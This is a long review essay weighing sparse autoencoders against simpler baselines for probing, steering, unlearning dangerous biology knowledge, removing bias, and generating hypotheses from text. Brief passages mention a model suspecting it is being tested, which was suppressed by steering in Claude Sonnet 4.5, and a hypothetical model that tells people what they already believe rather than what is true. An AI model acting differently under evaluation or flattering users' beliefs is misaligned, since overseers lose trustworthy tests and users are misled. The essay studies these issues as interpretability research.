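Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology-related dataset. They had used each latent's highest value across the prompt instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. They then trained a baseline probe that also used the whole prompt, learning how much weight to give each token. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline.

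The team also compared eight SAE designs, published between 2023 and late 2024. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

#### The choice of layer

One reader objected that the study used the same layer for every task. A model might represent a concept with a few clean latents at one layer and only as a blend of weak ones at another. Only a dense probe can combine many weak signals, so a poor choice of layer hurts the sparse probe more. Another participant in the discussion doubted that using one layer made much difference but agreed that it somewhat favoured the dense probes.

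The objection is stronger because the team chose layer 20 after finding that the baselines did best there. To fix this, the reader proposed adding every method to the toolbox at a range of layers. That would be a fairer test, but to change the conclusion it would have to overturn a result that held across many datasets and conditions.

#### Finding faults in datasets

SAE probes did seem useful for exposing bad data, because researchers can read the labels of the latents the probes use. Smith and colleagues noticed that a question-mark latent separated their harmful and harmless prompts, and doubted they would have caught this with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found a punctuation latent that helped distinguish AI-written from human text. In that dataset, the AI text tended to end with a full stop and the human text with a space.

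They then found the same fault without an SAE. They ran their ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. An SAE latent also led them to ungrammatical sentences labelled correct in a well-known grammar dataset. Logistic regression could pick out such sentences too, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled examples.

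SAEs and linear probes seem tied for this use. SAEs were more convenient because public websites already provide labelled latents. They can also show several patterns separately, while a linear probe gives one blended direction. Seeing the patterns separately could matter when the fault is only the second or third strongest pattern in the data.

### What the test says about SAEs

In the exchange on X, Nanda wrote that people had originally hoped SAEs would provide unknown discoveries, crisp concepts and a complete decomposition. The probing work was meant to test the last two, and Nanda thought that a complete, crisp decomposition should have done better. Marks disputed this, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe much on unfamiliar data.

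A commenter under the post by Smith and colleagues gave a reason to side with Marks. The model may have its own concept that is close to harmful intent but not identical, perhaps with a correlation of 0.98. An SAE that found the model's concept exactly would lose to a probe trained on the human labels, even though the model's concept is the one interpretability researchers want to understand. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it is about to refuse. *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark that scores detection as well as steering, reduces this mismatch for some tasks by taking concepts from lists of SAE labels.

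There is also direct evidence that sparse-probing scores measure little of what an SAE has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with some parts kept random scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. In Chanin's audit, even the more reliable version of the test, with 113 datasets, distinguished poorly between variants of the same design.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, offer some support for Nanda. They built artificial activations from known concepts and left certain combinations out of the training data. A method that computes the sparse code separately for each activation recovered the concepts almost perfectly on the new combinations when it had the true dictionary. The same method failed with the dictionary an SAE had learned, so the main fault was in the SAE's learned directions.

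They also argue that linear probes have a limit of their own. When a model packs many concepts into few entries, a straight boundary between two classes of concepts can become curved in the activations. Suppose a model has a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method needs about

100 × ln(1,000,000 / 100) ≈ 920

entries to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000. On activations from Pythia-70M, a very small model, their method with a learned dictionary did beat probes on the raw activations.

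So a much better dictionary could in principle beat a linear probe, and the losses so far may reflect poor SAEs. But the artificial task assumed that the label depended on one of the sparse concepts. Marks and the commenter doubt that this holds for harmful intent, so the dispute remains open.

Marks would accept a different probing test, in which someone reads the latents' labels and decides which ones the classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this on three shifted datasets. They took the eight strongest latents for each task and had a language model, which knew how the data would change, rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the drop in AUC between familiar and unfamiliar data. A larger trial of this kind would be more useful than another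 round of ordinary sparse probing.

#### Whether a linear probe counts as interpretability

Marks's test is whether anyone uses the direction a probe finds. By that test, the harmful-intent probe was ordinary machine learning. The probe that revealed the punctuation fault was closer to interpretability, because researchers learned something by examining what it responded to.

A direction that classifies well may still not be one the model uses. Another commenter under the DeepMind post reported that, in work from 2023, probe directions were good for classification but largely reflected spurious correlations and didn't work for steering. Researchers also run control tasks with arbitrary labels to check how much of a probe's score comes from training the probe. These concerns matter to anyone who treats a probe's success as a discovery about the model, but not to someone who only wants a detector.

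### A case where SAE probes won

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes how the interpretability company helped Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the team trained its detectors on synthetic messages and then tested them on real ones, in English and Japanese.

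The SAE probe performed better on real messages than probes on the raw activations, including ones that learned which tokens to weight. Unlike the sparse probes described above, it fed the latents to a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Goodfire suggested several reasons for the unusual result: the shift in the data may have been larger than in earlier studies, the SAE had fewer latents for its size, the task was to classify each token instead of a whole prompt, and much of the text was Japanese. In a separate comparison on synthetic data, the SAE probe had no advantage on English-only text.

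However, the team also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the same task. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of personal details and beat it when partial matches counted. Goodfire still favors probes because a company can add new detectors cheaply without retraining the old ones, but probes on raw activations have the same advantage.

Rakuten deployed the SAE probe. It beat other probes and tied with or lost to fine-tuning, but the company that reported these results had a stake in the outcome.

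### When people need to read the classifier

A detector may need to be explainable as well as accurate. A student accused of handing in AI-written work, for example, may want to know what the detector picked up on, and a dense probe offers no explanation in words. To provide one, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, labelled SAE latents at four layers of Gemma 2 2B, discarded those whose labels predicted their activity poorly, and trained a linear classifier on the rest. For each decision, the detector gives the labels of the latents that contributed most.

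They compared it with four existing detectors, a fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, and gram2vec, a readable classifier that uses grammar and punctuation. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed AI texts and false alarms into one number out of 100. The training texts came from the COLING collection, and RAID is a separate benchmark.

| Detector | COLING, familiar data | COLING, unfamiliar data | RAID |
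|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| gram2vec | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Best existing detector in each column | 74.4 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Labelled latents from the original model | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Labelled latents from the fine-tuned model | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |

With latents from the original model, the readable detector scored 7 points lower than the fine-tuned model on familiar data and 17 points higher on unfamiliar COLING data. The gap on familiar data is larger when false accusations are the main worry. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 81% of the AI texts in that data, while the fine-tuned model caught 99%. Dugan and colleagues also note that the training and test collections share some sources, so the unfamiliar data may be easier than truly new text.

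Dugan and colleagues' baselines do not include the obvious comparison, a dense linear probe on the same original model. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations from an unmodified Llama model and compared them with 16 other detectors. The probes improved AUC on unfamiliar data by 11 points and came close to their best performance with fewer than 100 training texts, which suggests that such a probe would be a strong baseline. Dugan and colleagues suspect that language models learn to separate AI text from human text before anyone trains a detector. If so, their good results on unfamiliar data may come more from the original model's activations than from the SAE.

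The lack of a dense probe baseline matters less here than it would for a claim about accuracy, because a dense probe would not provide the explanations, though it would show any accuracy lost in getting them. The SAE detector clearly beat gram2vec, the readable alternative, on the COLING and RAID data.

The explanations are only partly reliable. In an informal check, about half of the labels the team examined described their latents almost perfectly, while the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The team also had a language model rewrite AI-written peer reviews to remove the patterns the detector listed as most important. For one version of the detector, three rounds of rewriting changed the verdict on only 22% of the reviews, because the decision depended on about 150 latents and the list showed only ten in each direction. Someone contesting that detector's verdict would have seen some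 of the reasons for it, but too few to predict what would change it.

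## Changing what a model does, compared with prompting and deletion

Besides using SAE latents in detectors, which only read a model's activations, people have proposed using them to change the activations so that the model writes about a chosen subject, loses dangerous knowledge, or stops relying on someone's gender. Each of these tasks has competing methods that don't need an SAE. For example, a sentence in the prompt can tell the model what subject to write about.

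### Steering towards a concept

*AXBENCH* compares SAEs and prompting on the same steering test. For each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, the team sampled 500 labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists latents with their automatic labels. Each label served as a concept, and the SAE steered with the latent that carried it. This gives the SAE an advantage, because real users would have to search for a latent, and their concept may not have one. But it also makes the SAE's results depend on how well each label describes its latent, and the team warns that these labels lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

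The team steered the model by adding the latent's decoder column to its activations while it answered ten ordinary instructions. They tried 14 strengths, chose the best strength using five of the instructions, and scored the answers to the other five. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept in every answer, and the team placed that instruction before the user's request.

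A language model then graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept (c), how relevant it was to the instruction (r) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f),

which counts as zero if any grade is zero. An answer with grades of 1, 2 and 2 gets 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept gets 0, and so does one that repeats the concept until it stops making sense.

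Averaged over the four layers, prompting scored 0.894 and the SAE 0.165. Prompting beat the SAE on 94.5% of concepts, counting ties as half. LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning that learns small edits to the activations, scored 0.741. A mean-difference vector, which is the average activation on text containing the concept minus the average on text without it, scored 0.239. The SAE lost to this vector by much less than to the other methods, and this is the closest comparison because both add one fixed direction.

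The team also used labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept. This scored 0.157, slightly worse than picking latents by their own labels. So a latent that detects a concept well may be bad at producing it.

#### Attempts to close the gap

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, built a filter on this last point. They distinguish latents that mostly respond to the input from latents that mostly affect the output. For example, when they turned up a latent that activates on the word "primary", the model wrote nothing about primaries, and at high strength it kept repeating "school", as if finishing the phrase "primary school". When they turned up a latent that promotes the word "hair" to the right strength, the model wrote a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

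Their test for the second kind takes one run of the model and no labelled data. They list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder column promotes most, strongly amplify the latent after the neutral opening "In my experience," and measure the probability of whichever of those tokens is then most likely. After they removed latents below a threshold of 0.1, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. The figures in *AXBENCH* were 0.191 and 0.140, so this looks like a threefold improvement.

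Much of the improvement didn't come from the filter. When Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark without it, they already got 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they had drawn different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Compared with that rerun, the filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, and the SAE is no help with those concepts. The prompting scores of 1.075 and 1.072 cover all 500 concepts. In a separate sample of latents from every layer, a threshold ten times looser already removed about 60% of them.

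*From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for this by measuring scores across different shares of concepts kept. It uses a language model to judge whether a latent will steer well, based on descriptions of what activates the latent and how it affects the output. On Gemma 2 2B, this filter scored 23.2% higher than no filter and 30.5% higher than the filter from Arad and colleagues. These figures imply that the earlier filter did slightly worse than no filter on this measure. The unfiltered score was 0.140, so a 23% gain brings the average to roughly 0.17, while prompting had scored 0.731 at the same layer.

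The labels may have been the problem. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced them with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on Stack Exchange posts. They matched latents to tags by how often each latent activated on posts with that tag, kept the 50 best matches for each forum, and tuned the steering strength for each match. On several forums, SAE steering then roughly equalled the score that *AXBENCH* gives for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning (about 0.6 on the 9B model).

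This is decent evidence that bad labels had limited SAEs' performance. But the new tags were also easier concepts, and prompting improved on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen say their steering is "still not fully competitive with prompting". They add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers trained the model to follow instructions. That would matter when comparing theories of how models work, but the baseline is fair for someone choosing a tool, because they already have the benefit of that training.

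SAEs do better against other steering vectors when they use many latents at once. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) used labelled pairs of outputs to choose latents, and added similar latents that the usual rankings miss. On Llama 2 7B, their best SAE method steered sentiment successfully 67% of the time, compared with 45% for a mean-difference vector, 48% for a probe's direction and 38% with no steering. On Gemma 2 2B the advantage was smaller, and there was none on a task about conflicting facts. They did not test prompting as a baseline, so these results provide little evidence about whether to steer with an SAE instead of writing an instruction.

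#### Prompting no longer beats every kind of steering

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a steering prompt changes some tokens' activations a great deal and others hardly at all, whereas most steering methods apply the same strength to every token. They then trained vectors at every layer, with a strength that varies by token, to reproduce the prompt's effect. The vectors scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 1.075 for prompting. On the 2B model, the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

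Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors that change only four tokens of the prompt. The vectors scored higher than prompting on Gemma 2 2B (0.803 to 0.698) and, across 100 concepts, on Qwen2.5-32B (1.102 to 1.060), but lower on Gemma 2 9B.

None of these vectors comes from an SAE. The table shows how the methods compare on Gemma 2 9B at layer 20.

| Method | Needs labelled examples of the concept? | Score |
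|---|---|---|
| Trained vectors, Heyman and Vandeputte | Yes | 1.120 |
| Prompting | No | 1.075 |
| Trained vectors, Bao and colleagues | Yes | 0.905 |
| LoReFT fine-tuning | Yes | 0.777 |
| SAE latents that pass the filter, Arad and colleagues | No | 0.546 |
| Mean-difference vector | Yes | 0.322 |
| SAE latents, rerun without the filter | No | 0.293 |
| SAE latents, *AXBENCH* | No | 0.191 |

Prompting therefore still beats SAEs by a wide margin, while the best trained vectors match or beat prompting. Combining steering with a prompt can also work better than the prompt alone. Heyman and Vandeputte tested instructions about format, such as asking for two sections. On Gemma 2 9B, a prompt alone produced the right format 85.7% of the time, and adding a trained vector raised this to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. The same experiment would be worth running with an SAE latent in place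 of the trained vector.

### When a prompt is not available

Prompting works only if the model obeys the prompt. Bao and colleagues made the user's request contradict the steering by having a language model add demands to leave the concept out. Prompting resisted these demands least. Vectors acting on every token resisted them most, but did a lot of damage to the model's other abilities. On a short test of school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-32B got 97% right without steering, 93% with a steering prompt and about 7% with such a vector. The four-token vectors kept it at about 79% but were less resistant to the contrary demands.

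In other cases the instruction itself would spoil the result. Telling a model to ignore any sign that it is being tested suggests that it is being tested, which is presumably one reason Anthropic used steering to suppress this kind of suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Investigators also steer models for a different purpose, to bring out hidden behaviour.) A prompt is also a poor tool for a model without instruction training, or wherever users can read or delete the prompt.

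Prompting is ruled out in these cases, but SAEs still have to compete with fine-tuning and other steering vectors. In the original benchmark, SAE latents lost to fine-tuning, to mean-difference vectors and to the best trained vector, which averaged 0.543, though they beat two weaker trained vectors. SAEs also failed to beat a simple steering vector in the Claude case. Bao and colleagues compared prompting with trained vectors under attack, so their result isn't evidence for or against SAEs.

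The advantage of SAEs over these rivals is that they need no labelled examples of the concept. For most concepts this saves very little. *AXBENCH* used 144 training examples per concept, all written by language models, at less than $0.00006 each, or under one cent per concept. An SAE latent is the natural choice for steering only when a prompt won't work and nobody can produce even a small set of examples, and no experiment described so far tests that combination.

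### Removing dangerous knowledge

Telling a model not to discuss biological weapons is weak protection, because a determined user will look for a way around the instruction. Researchers have therefore tried unlearning, which aims to remove the knowledge itself.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used sparse autoencoders to try to remove knowledge from two small Gemma models in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They used the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. A model can get a quarter of these right by guessing, so they kept only those it answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. For one model, that left 172 of 1,273 questions.

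To choose latents, Farrell and colleagues discarded any that were often active on ordinary Wikipedia text and ranked the rest by how often they were active on text about dangerous biology. They then held the top latents at a negative value whenever they became active. Setting a latent to zero, the obvious way to delete a concept, did nothing useful. In one example, a latent for natural selection was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The model still gave the right answer with more than 99% confidence when the latent was set to zero, but it gave a wrong answer with the same confidence when the latent was set to about −20. This worked in 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer choices. The researchers point out that replacing a fact with a confident error is different from erasing it, and they weren't sure which is preferable.

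Farrell and colleagues compared intervening on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes a few of the model's layers. RMU trains the model so that its activations move towards a random vector on dangerous text but stay where they were on ordinary text. The two methods could remove similar amounts of biology knowledge. When they removed the same amount, the SAE method did more harm to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but interfered less with predicting ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the SAE approach would need much better SAEs or ways of intervening on them to succeed.

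RMU isn't a very strong baseline, however. After RMU, the model chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%, so some of its apparent forgetting may have been a bias toward that option. Other researchers had recovered a good part of the lost knowledge by removing one direction from the activations. SAE clamping has a similar weakness, since the weights still contain the knowledge and anyone who has them can leave the SAE out. It can protect a model only if people access it through a company's servers.

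#### Later unlearning methods

Two papers from 2025 attribute the shortcomings of the original SAE method to its crude clamping. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* reports that a modified procedure keeps more harmless knowledge than either the original method or RMU. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* makes the intervention depend on context, because the original method clamps a latent wherever it is active, whatever the rest of the text is about.

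Intervening only when a text is about dangerous biology is a sensible repair, and a reported win over RMU on side effects counts in its favor. But a system that first decides whether a text is about dangerous biology contains a detector, so the simple baseline it should have to beat is a linear probe that makes the model refuse. Probes have mostly beaten SAEs at detection. Farrell and colleagues had already wondered whether the SAE's encoder was just working as a classifier. In one of their two models, pushing along random directions whenever the chosen latents were active worked about as well as pushing along the latents' own directions.

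*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) has a cleaner design because it adds an SAE to RMU instead of replacing it. RMU's random target may point partly towards the dangerous topic, which would waste some of the training. The paper's method uses SAE latents to find the topic's directions and removes them from the target. RMU without the SAE is the obvious baseline, and the difference between the two results is the SAE's uplift. Directions found by a method that needs less compute, such as mean differences, would make a good second baseline.

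More recent work shows that a score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) taught four small models facts about invented authors, then suppressed the latents most specific to some of them. They measured selectivity, the added loss on the authors to forget divided by the added loss on the authors to keep. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 latents to 64,000, selectivity rose from 3.1 to 6.1 on a one-billion-parameter Llama model but fell slightly, from 2.3 to 2.0, on the smallest GPT-2. These results are useful to anyone who has already decided to use an SAE, but the main experiments compare SAEs only with one another, so a reader can't tell whether 6.1 is good.

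In the 2024 comparison, SAEs did worse than RMU on the measure closest to what users care about, but at least one later variant reportedly outperforms RMU. New methods were still appearing in September 2026, including *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026), which uses a modified SAE. Unlearning is less settled than steering, and a comparison with a probe and a refusal would do more to settle it than another comparison with RMU.

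### Removing a bias without labels for it

SHIFT, the technique for stopping a classifier of biographies from relying on gender, is the most interesting of these uses because it is meant for cases where labelled examples really are missing. Marks and co-workers introduced it in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using the Bias in Bios dataset. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses after training only on male professors and female nurses.

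Suppose the classifier's score is 2p + 3g, where a positive score means "professor" and a negative score means "nurse". Here p is +1 if the text describes a professor's work and −1 if it describes a nurse's, and g is +1 for male cues and −1 for female ones. In the training data, p and g always agree, so the classifier makes no mistakes and nothing in training pushes it to rely on p alone. But a female professor scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the classifier labels her a nurse.

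SHIFT finds the SAE latents that most influence the trained classifier's decisions. A person looks at what each latent responds to and marks those that seem to be about gender. The researchers then hold the marked latents at zero. In the toy case this sets g to 0, so the professor's score becomes 2 and the answer is right. The method doesn't require any biographies of female professors or texts labelled by gender.

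Deleting words like "she", "her" and "Mrs" from the biographies also sets g to roughly 0, so it isn't surprising that deletion gave similar results. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, and is now less confident that SHIFT would work on a more complicated bias. But Marks still sees a case for SHIFT, because once researchers know about an unwanted cue, SHIFT can remove it without labelled data that isolates the cue. Marks knows of only one other technique that can do this, the concept bottleneck network, which makes its predictions from concepts that people have named.

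That reply fails on this dataset. The condition that a method need no gender labels was supposed to exclude nearly every rival, but word deletion meets it too. Deletion needs a person who knows which words indicate gender, just as SHIFT needs a person who can recognise a gender latent, and the list of words is quicker to make than an SAE.

The reply is stronger for cues that aren't tied to particular words. Marks gives the example of a model that might be telling people either what it thinks is true or what they already think is true, which no list of words can distinguish. Labelled data is also harder to get in this case, though it may still be possible. A researcher could use questions where the user is plainly mistaken and the researcher knows the answer, then hope that the result carries over to questions nobody can check. If that hope is unreasonable, SHIFT could be useful where neither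 deletion nor training on examples would work.

For SHIFT to work here, the SAE needs one latent for "what is true" and another for "what this person believes", with labels good enough for someone to tell them apart. This is hard to meet because latents often miss cases of their own concept or have labels that are too broad. Someone with no data that separates the two cues also can't check the result. With the biographies, researchers can test SHIFT on female professors and male nurses held out of the training data. Without such data, they would have to trust that the right latents are off.

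In a useful intermediate experiment, researchers could pick a cue found in a text's style instead of its vocabulary, withhold all the data that separates it from the intended signal, and compare SHIFT with word deletion and with a language model told to rewrite each text without the cue. The rewriting baseline is the more serious threat to SHIFT because it needs no labels, costs very little to run, and isn't limited to a list of words. So far, SHIFT and word deletion have been compared on only one dataset, where they tied.

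## Finding unknown patterns in text, compared with summaries written by language models

Detection, steering and unlearning start from a concept that someone has already named, but other tasks require finding one without a list of candidates. For example, a news site may want to know what makes readers click on a headline, or a company may want to know how its new model behaves differently from the old one. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially good at such tasks, and the evidence for SAEs is better for these tasks than for detection or steering.

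### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues sort results by whether the concept is an input or an output. If someone asks a tool to detect mentions of dogs, or to make a model less sycophantic, the concept is an input. SAEs had mostly lost to simple baselines at such tasks. If someone asks which concepts predict clicks, the concept is an output, and SAEs had done well at this. (Peng and colleagues also count circuit tracing, which follows how a model computes an answer, as a success of this kind.)

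Here, a concept is "unknown" if researchers don't know that it answers the question they are studying, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may know the concept of surprise well but not know that headlines about surprise get more clicks.

One reason to expect SAEs to do well is that they provide a list of concepts long enough to contain good answers and short enough for a computer to test every entry. Another is that errors matter less in discovery than in detection. If a latent misses a tenth of the texts that express its concept, a detector built on it misses them too, but the latent can still suggest the concept to researchers. They can then test the concept without the SAE, for example by having a language model mark every headline that expresses surprise and comparing the click rates of those headlines with those of the other headlines.

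Both points seem right, but a language model can also describe how two sets of texts differ without anyone naming a concept in advance, so its summary is the natural baseline for finding unknown patterns.

### Hypotheses about what predicts an outcome

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced a method called HypotheSAEs, which looks for concepts that predict an outcome such as clicks. The same five researchers later wrote the position paper, and this is their main example of an SAE succeeding. The method has four steps:

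1. An embedding model turns each text into a single vector of 1,536 numbers.
2. The researchers train a small SAE, with roughly a thousand latents, on these vectors. This gives a sparse code for each text.
3. A regression predicts the outcome from the codes. It penalises large weights, much as an SAE penalises large codes, and the researchers adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents (or however many hypotheses they want) have a nonzero weight.
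4. For each of these latents, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and writes a label for what sets them apart. It does this three times, and a smaller model tests the labels on 200 texts to choose the best.

The researchers use the labels as hypotheses. Calling this repurposing is slightly generous, because they train a new SAE for each dataset, on embeddings of whole texts instead of a language model's activations.

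#### From a predictive latent to a predictive label

The third step finds latents that predict the outcome, but the researcher wants labels that predict it. Movva and colleagues prove a result that connects the two. They define the separation of a latent as the difference in the average outcome between texts that activate it and texts that don't, ignoring the sign. The separation of a label is the same difference between texts it applies to and texts it doesn't. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then

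separation of label ≥ separation of latent − δ,

where δ measures how badly the label fits. To calculate it, take how often the latent is active when the label applies, and how often the label applies when the latent is active. Subtract the smaller of these from 1, then divide by the share of texts without the latent or the share without the label, whichever is smaller.

Suppose headlines that activate a latent win their click tests 60% of the time and other headlines win 40% of the time, so the latent's separation is 0.20. If the label and the latent agree at least 90% of the time in both directions, and each is absent from 90% of headlines, δ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The label's separation is then at least 0.09. If they agree only 80% of the time, δ is about 0.22 and the result no longer guarantees that the label's separation is positive.

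The significant headline hypotheses had separations between 0.09 and 0.26, so a label would have to be very accurate for this guarantee to help. The evidence for a hypothesis therefore comes from the test on held-out texts. GPT-4o-mini marked which of these texts each label applied to, and a regression on all 20 labels showed which ones still predicted the outcome after controlling for the others.

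#### Scores against the baselines

Movva and colleagues used three real datasets. One contains pairs of headlines for the same article, with a record of which got more clicks. The second contains restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and the third contains speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07 with the speaker's party. They compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods:

- BERTopic groups texts by topic, and a language model names each group.
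- NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome, has a language model describe its neurons, and refines the descriptions.
- HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples, asks for hypotheses, and asks for new ones based on the examples that the first ones get wrong.

| Method | Significant hypotheses, out of 60 | Headlines (AUC) | Speeches (AUC) | Reviews (R²) | Cost on speeches |
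|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.76 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 24 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 23 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.78 | $11.02 |

HypoGeniC's hypotheses explained the largest share of the variation in star ratings (R²), partly because some of them, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", nearly restate the rating. HypotheSAEs gave more specific hypotheses about food poisoning, aggressive staff and dishonest business practices.

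The researchers also built three tests with known answers, using the topics that people had assigned to Wikipedia articles and congressional bills. HypotheSAEs had the best score on eight of nine measures. BERTopic beat it on the ninth, which measured how closely the hypotheses about bills matched the true topics in meaning, by 0.88 to 0.78.

HypotheSAEs did beat published methods, but the count of significant hypotheses overstates its lead. On headlines and speeches, it scored only 0.02 or 0.03 higher than the runner-up at predicting the outcome. The count depends heavily on avoiding repetition, because similar hypotheses weaken each other's significance in the regression. HypotheSAEs chooses its latents jointly, which discourages repetition, whereas HypoGeniC produced two nearly identical hypotheses about wanting to return to a restaurant. A language model told to merge duplicates and suggest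 replacements might have closed some of the gap. HypoGeniC also used GPT-4o-mini to propose hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o to write its labels.

In other ways the comparison favoured the baselines, since Movva and colleagues let them use up to 50 times the money and running time of HypotheSAEs. The SAE itself also appears to contribute something, as Peng and colleagues report that choosing predictive entries from the embeddings without an SAE gave worse hypotheses.

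The cost difference matters most on large datasets. Saving ten dollars on the speeches would sway few researchers, but running NLParam or HypoGeniC on 200,000 reviews would have cost over $500 and taken 78 hours, compared with about $1 and 20 minutes for HypotheSAEs. The language-model methods have to process every text again for each hypothesis they test, while the SAE computes all its latents for a text at once.

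#### Word counts

Economists had already studied the congressional speeches by counting n-grams (short runs of words such as "oil companies") and had published 300 that were typical of one party or the other. Counts of these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding the 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant.

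This shows that the hypotheses contain information that the phrases miss. For example, "oil companies" is a Democratic phrase, but its count doesn't show that Democrats were criticising those companies, as the corresponding hypothesis does. However, the extra information may come from having a language model read each speech for 33 concepts, and hypotheses from another source might have added as much.

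Movva and colleagues also compared their headline hypotheses with five from an earlier study that used a language model. Those five reached an AUC of 0.59, and adding 15 from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.70. All 15 remained significant, but 15 hypotheses have an obvious advantage over five.

#### Patterns that predict the outcome for the wrong reason

A pattern can predict an outcome very well and still be of no interest to the researcher. In the main run, the strongest sign of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans held the majority at the time, so this probably reflects who was running the Senate's business more than what Republicans believed.

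Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, adapted HypotheSAEs to deal with this problem. In their example, mentioning national parks predicts a speaker's party because some states have much more public land than others. Comparing Republicans with Democrats from the same state would remove most of that effect. Their main method does this by subtracting each group's average (here, each state's) from its latents and outcomes before the regression. It also gives small groups extra weight so that large ones don't dominate the results.

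To test it, they built two collections of bills that differed in known ways on six topics, three in social policy and three in government and economics. Each method produced three hypotheses, and only the social-policy differences counted. The table gives F1 scores, this time out of 1.

| Method | Social policy is half of each collection | Social policy is a fifth of one collection |
|---|---|---|
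| Language model prompted directly, allowing for topic | 0.410 | 0.080 |
| Plain SAE selection, as in HypotheSAEs | 0.394 | 0.230 |
| Random baseline | 0.248 | 0.228 |
| SAE selection within topics, reweighted | 0.533 | 0.534 |

Direct prompting tied with plain SAE selection when the relevant bills were common. When they were rare, the SAE only matched the random baseline. It seemed far better than direct prompting because the language model did worse than random, presumably by describing the more common differences in government and economics.

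The adapted method did well in both cases. This supports the narrower claim that SAEs turn text into a fixed table of numbers that researchers can analyse with ordinary statistics. Xu and colleagues could correct for topic by changing one regression, without changing the SAE. On speeches and transcripts of maths lessons, experts also rated the hypotheses from the adapted methods as more useful than those found only by plain selection.

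Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses the same property for experiments in economics. For example, some participants in a trial might receive a piece of information, after which everyone writes about their reaction. Carlson passes each answer through a language model with an existing SAE, records which of about 10,000 concepts are present, and tests each concept for a difference between the two groups. With this many tests, some concepts would appear to differ by chance, but Carlson proves that a stricter procedure can, in large samples, limit the chance of exceeding a chosen number of false discoveries.

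A similar guarantee is hard to give for a language model's summary, because nobody knows how many possible differences the model considered before writing it. Carlson's method reproduced findings from three published studies, refined others and found some new ones. But Carlson compares it with hand-coding and other ways of generating hypotheses only by argument, so it isn't clear whether those methods would also have found the new ones.

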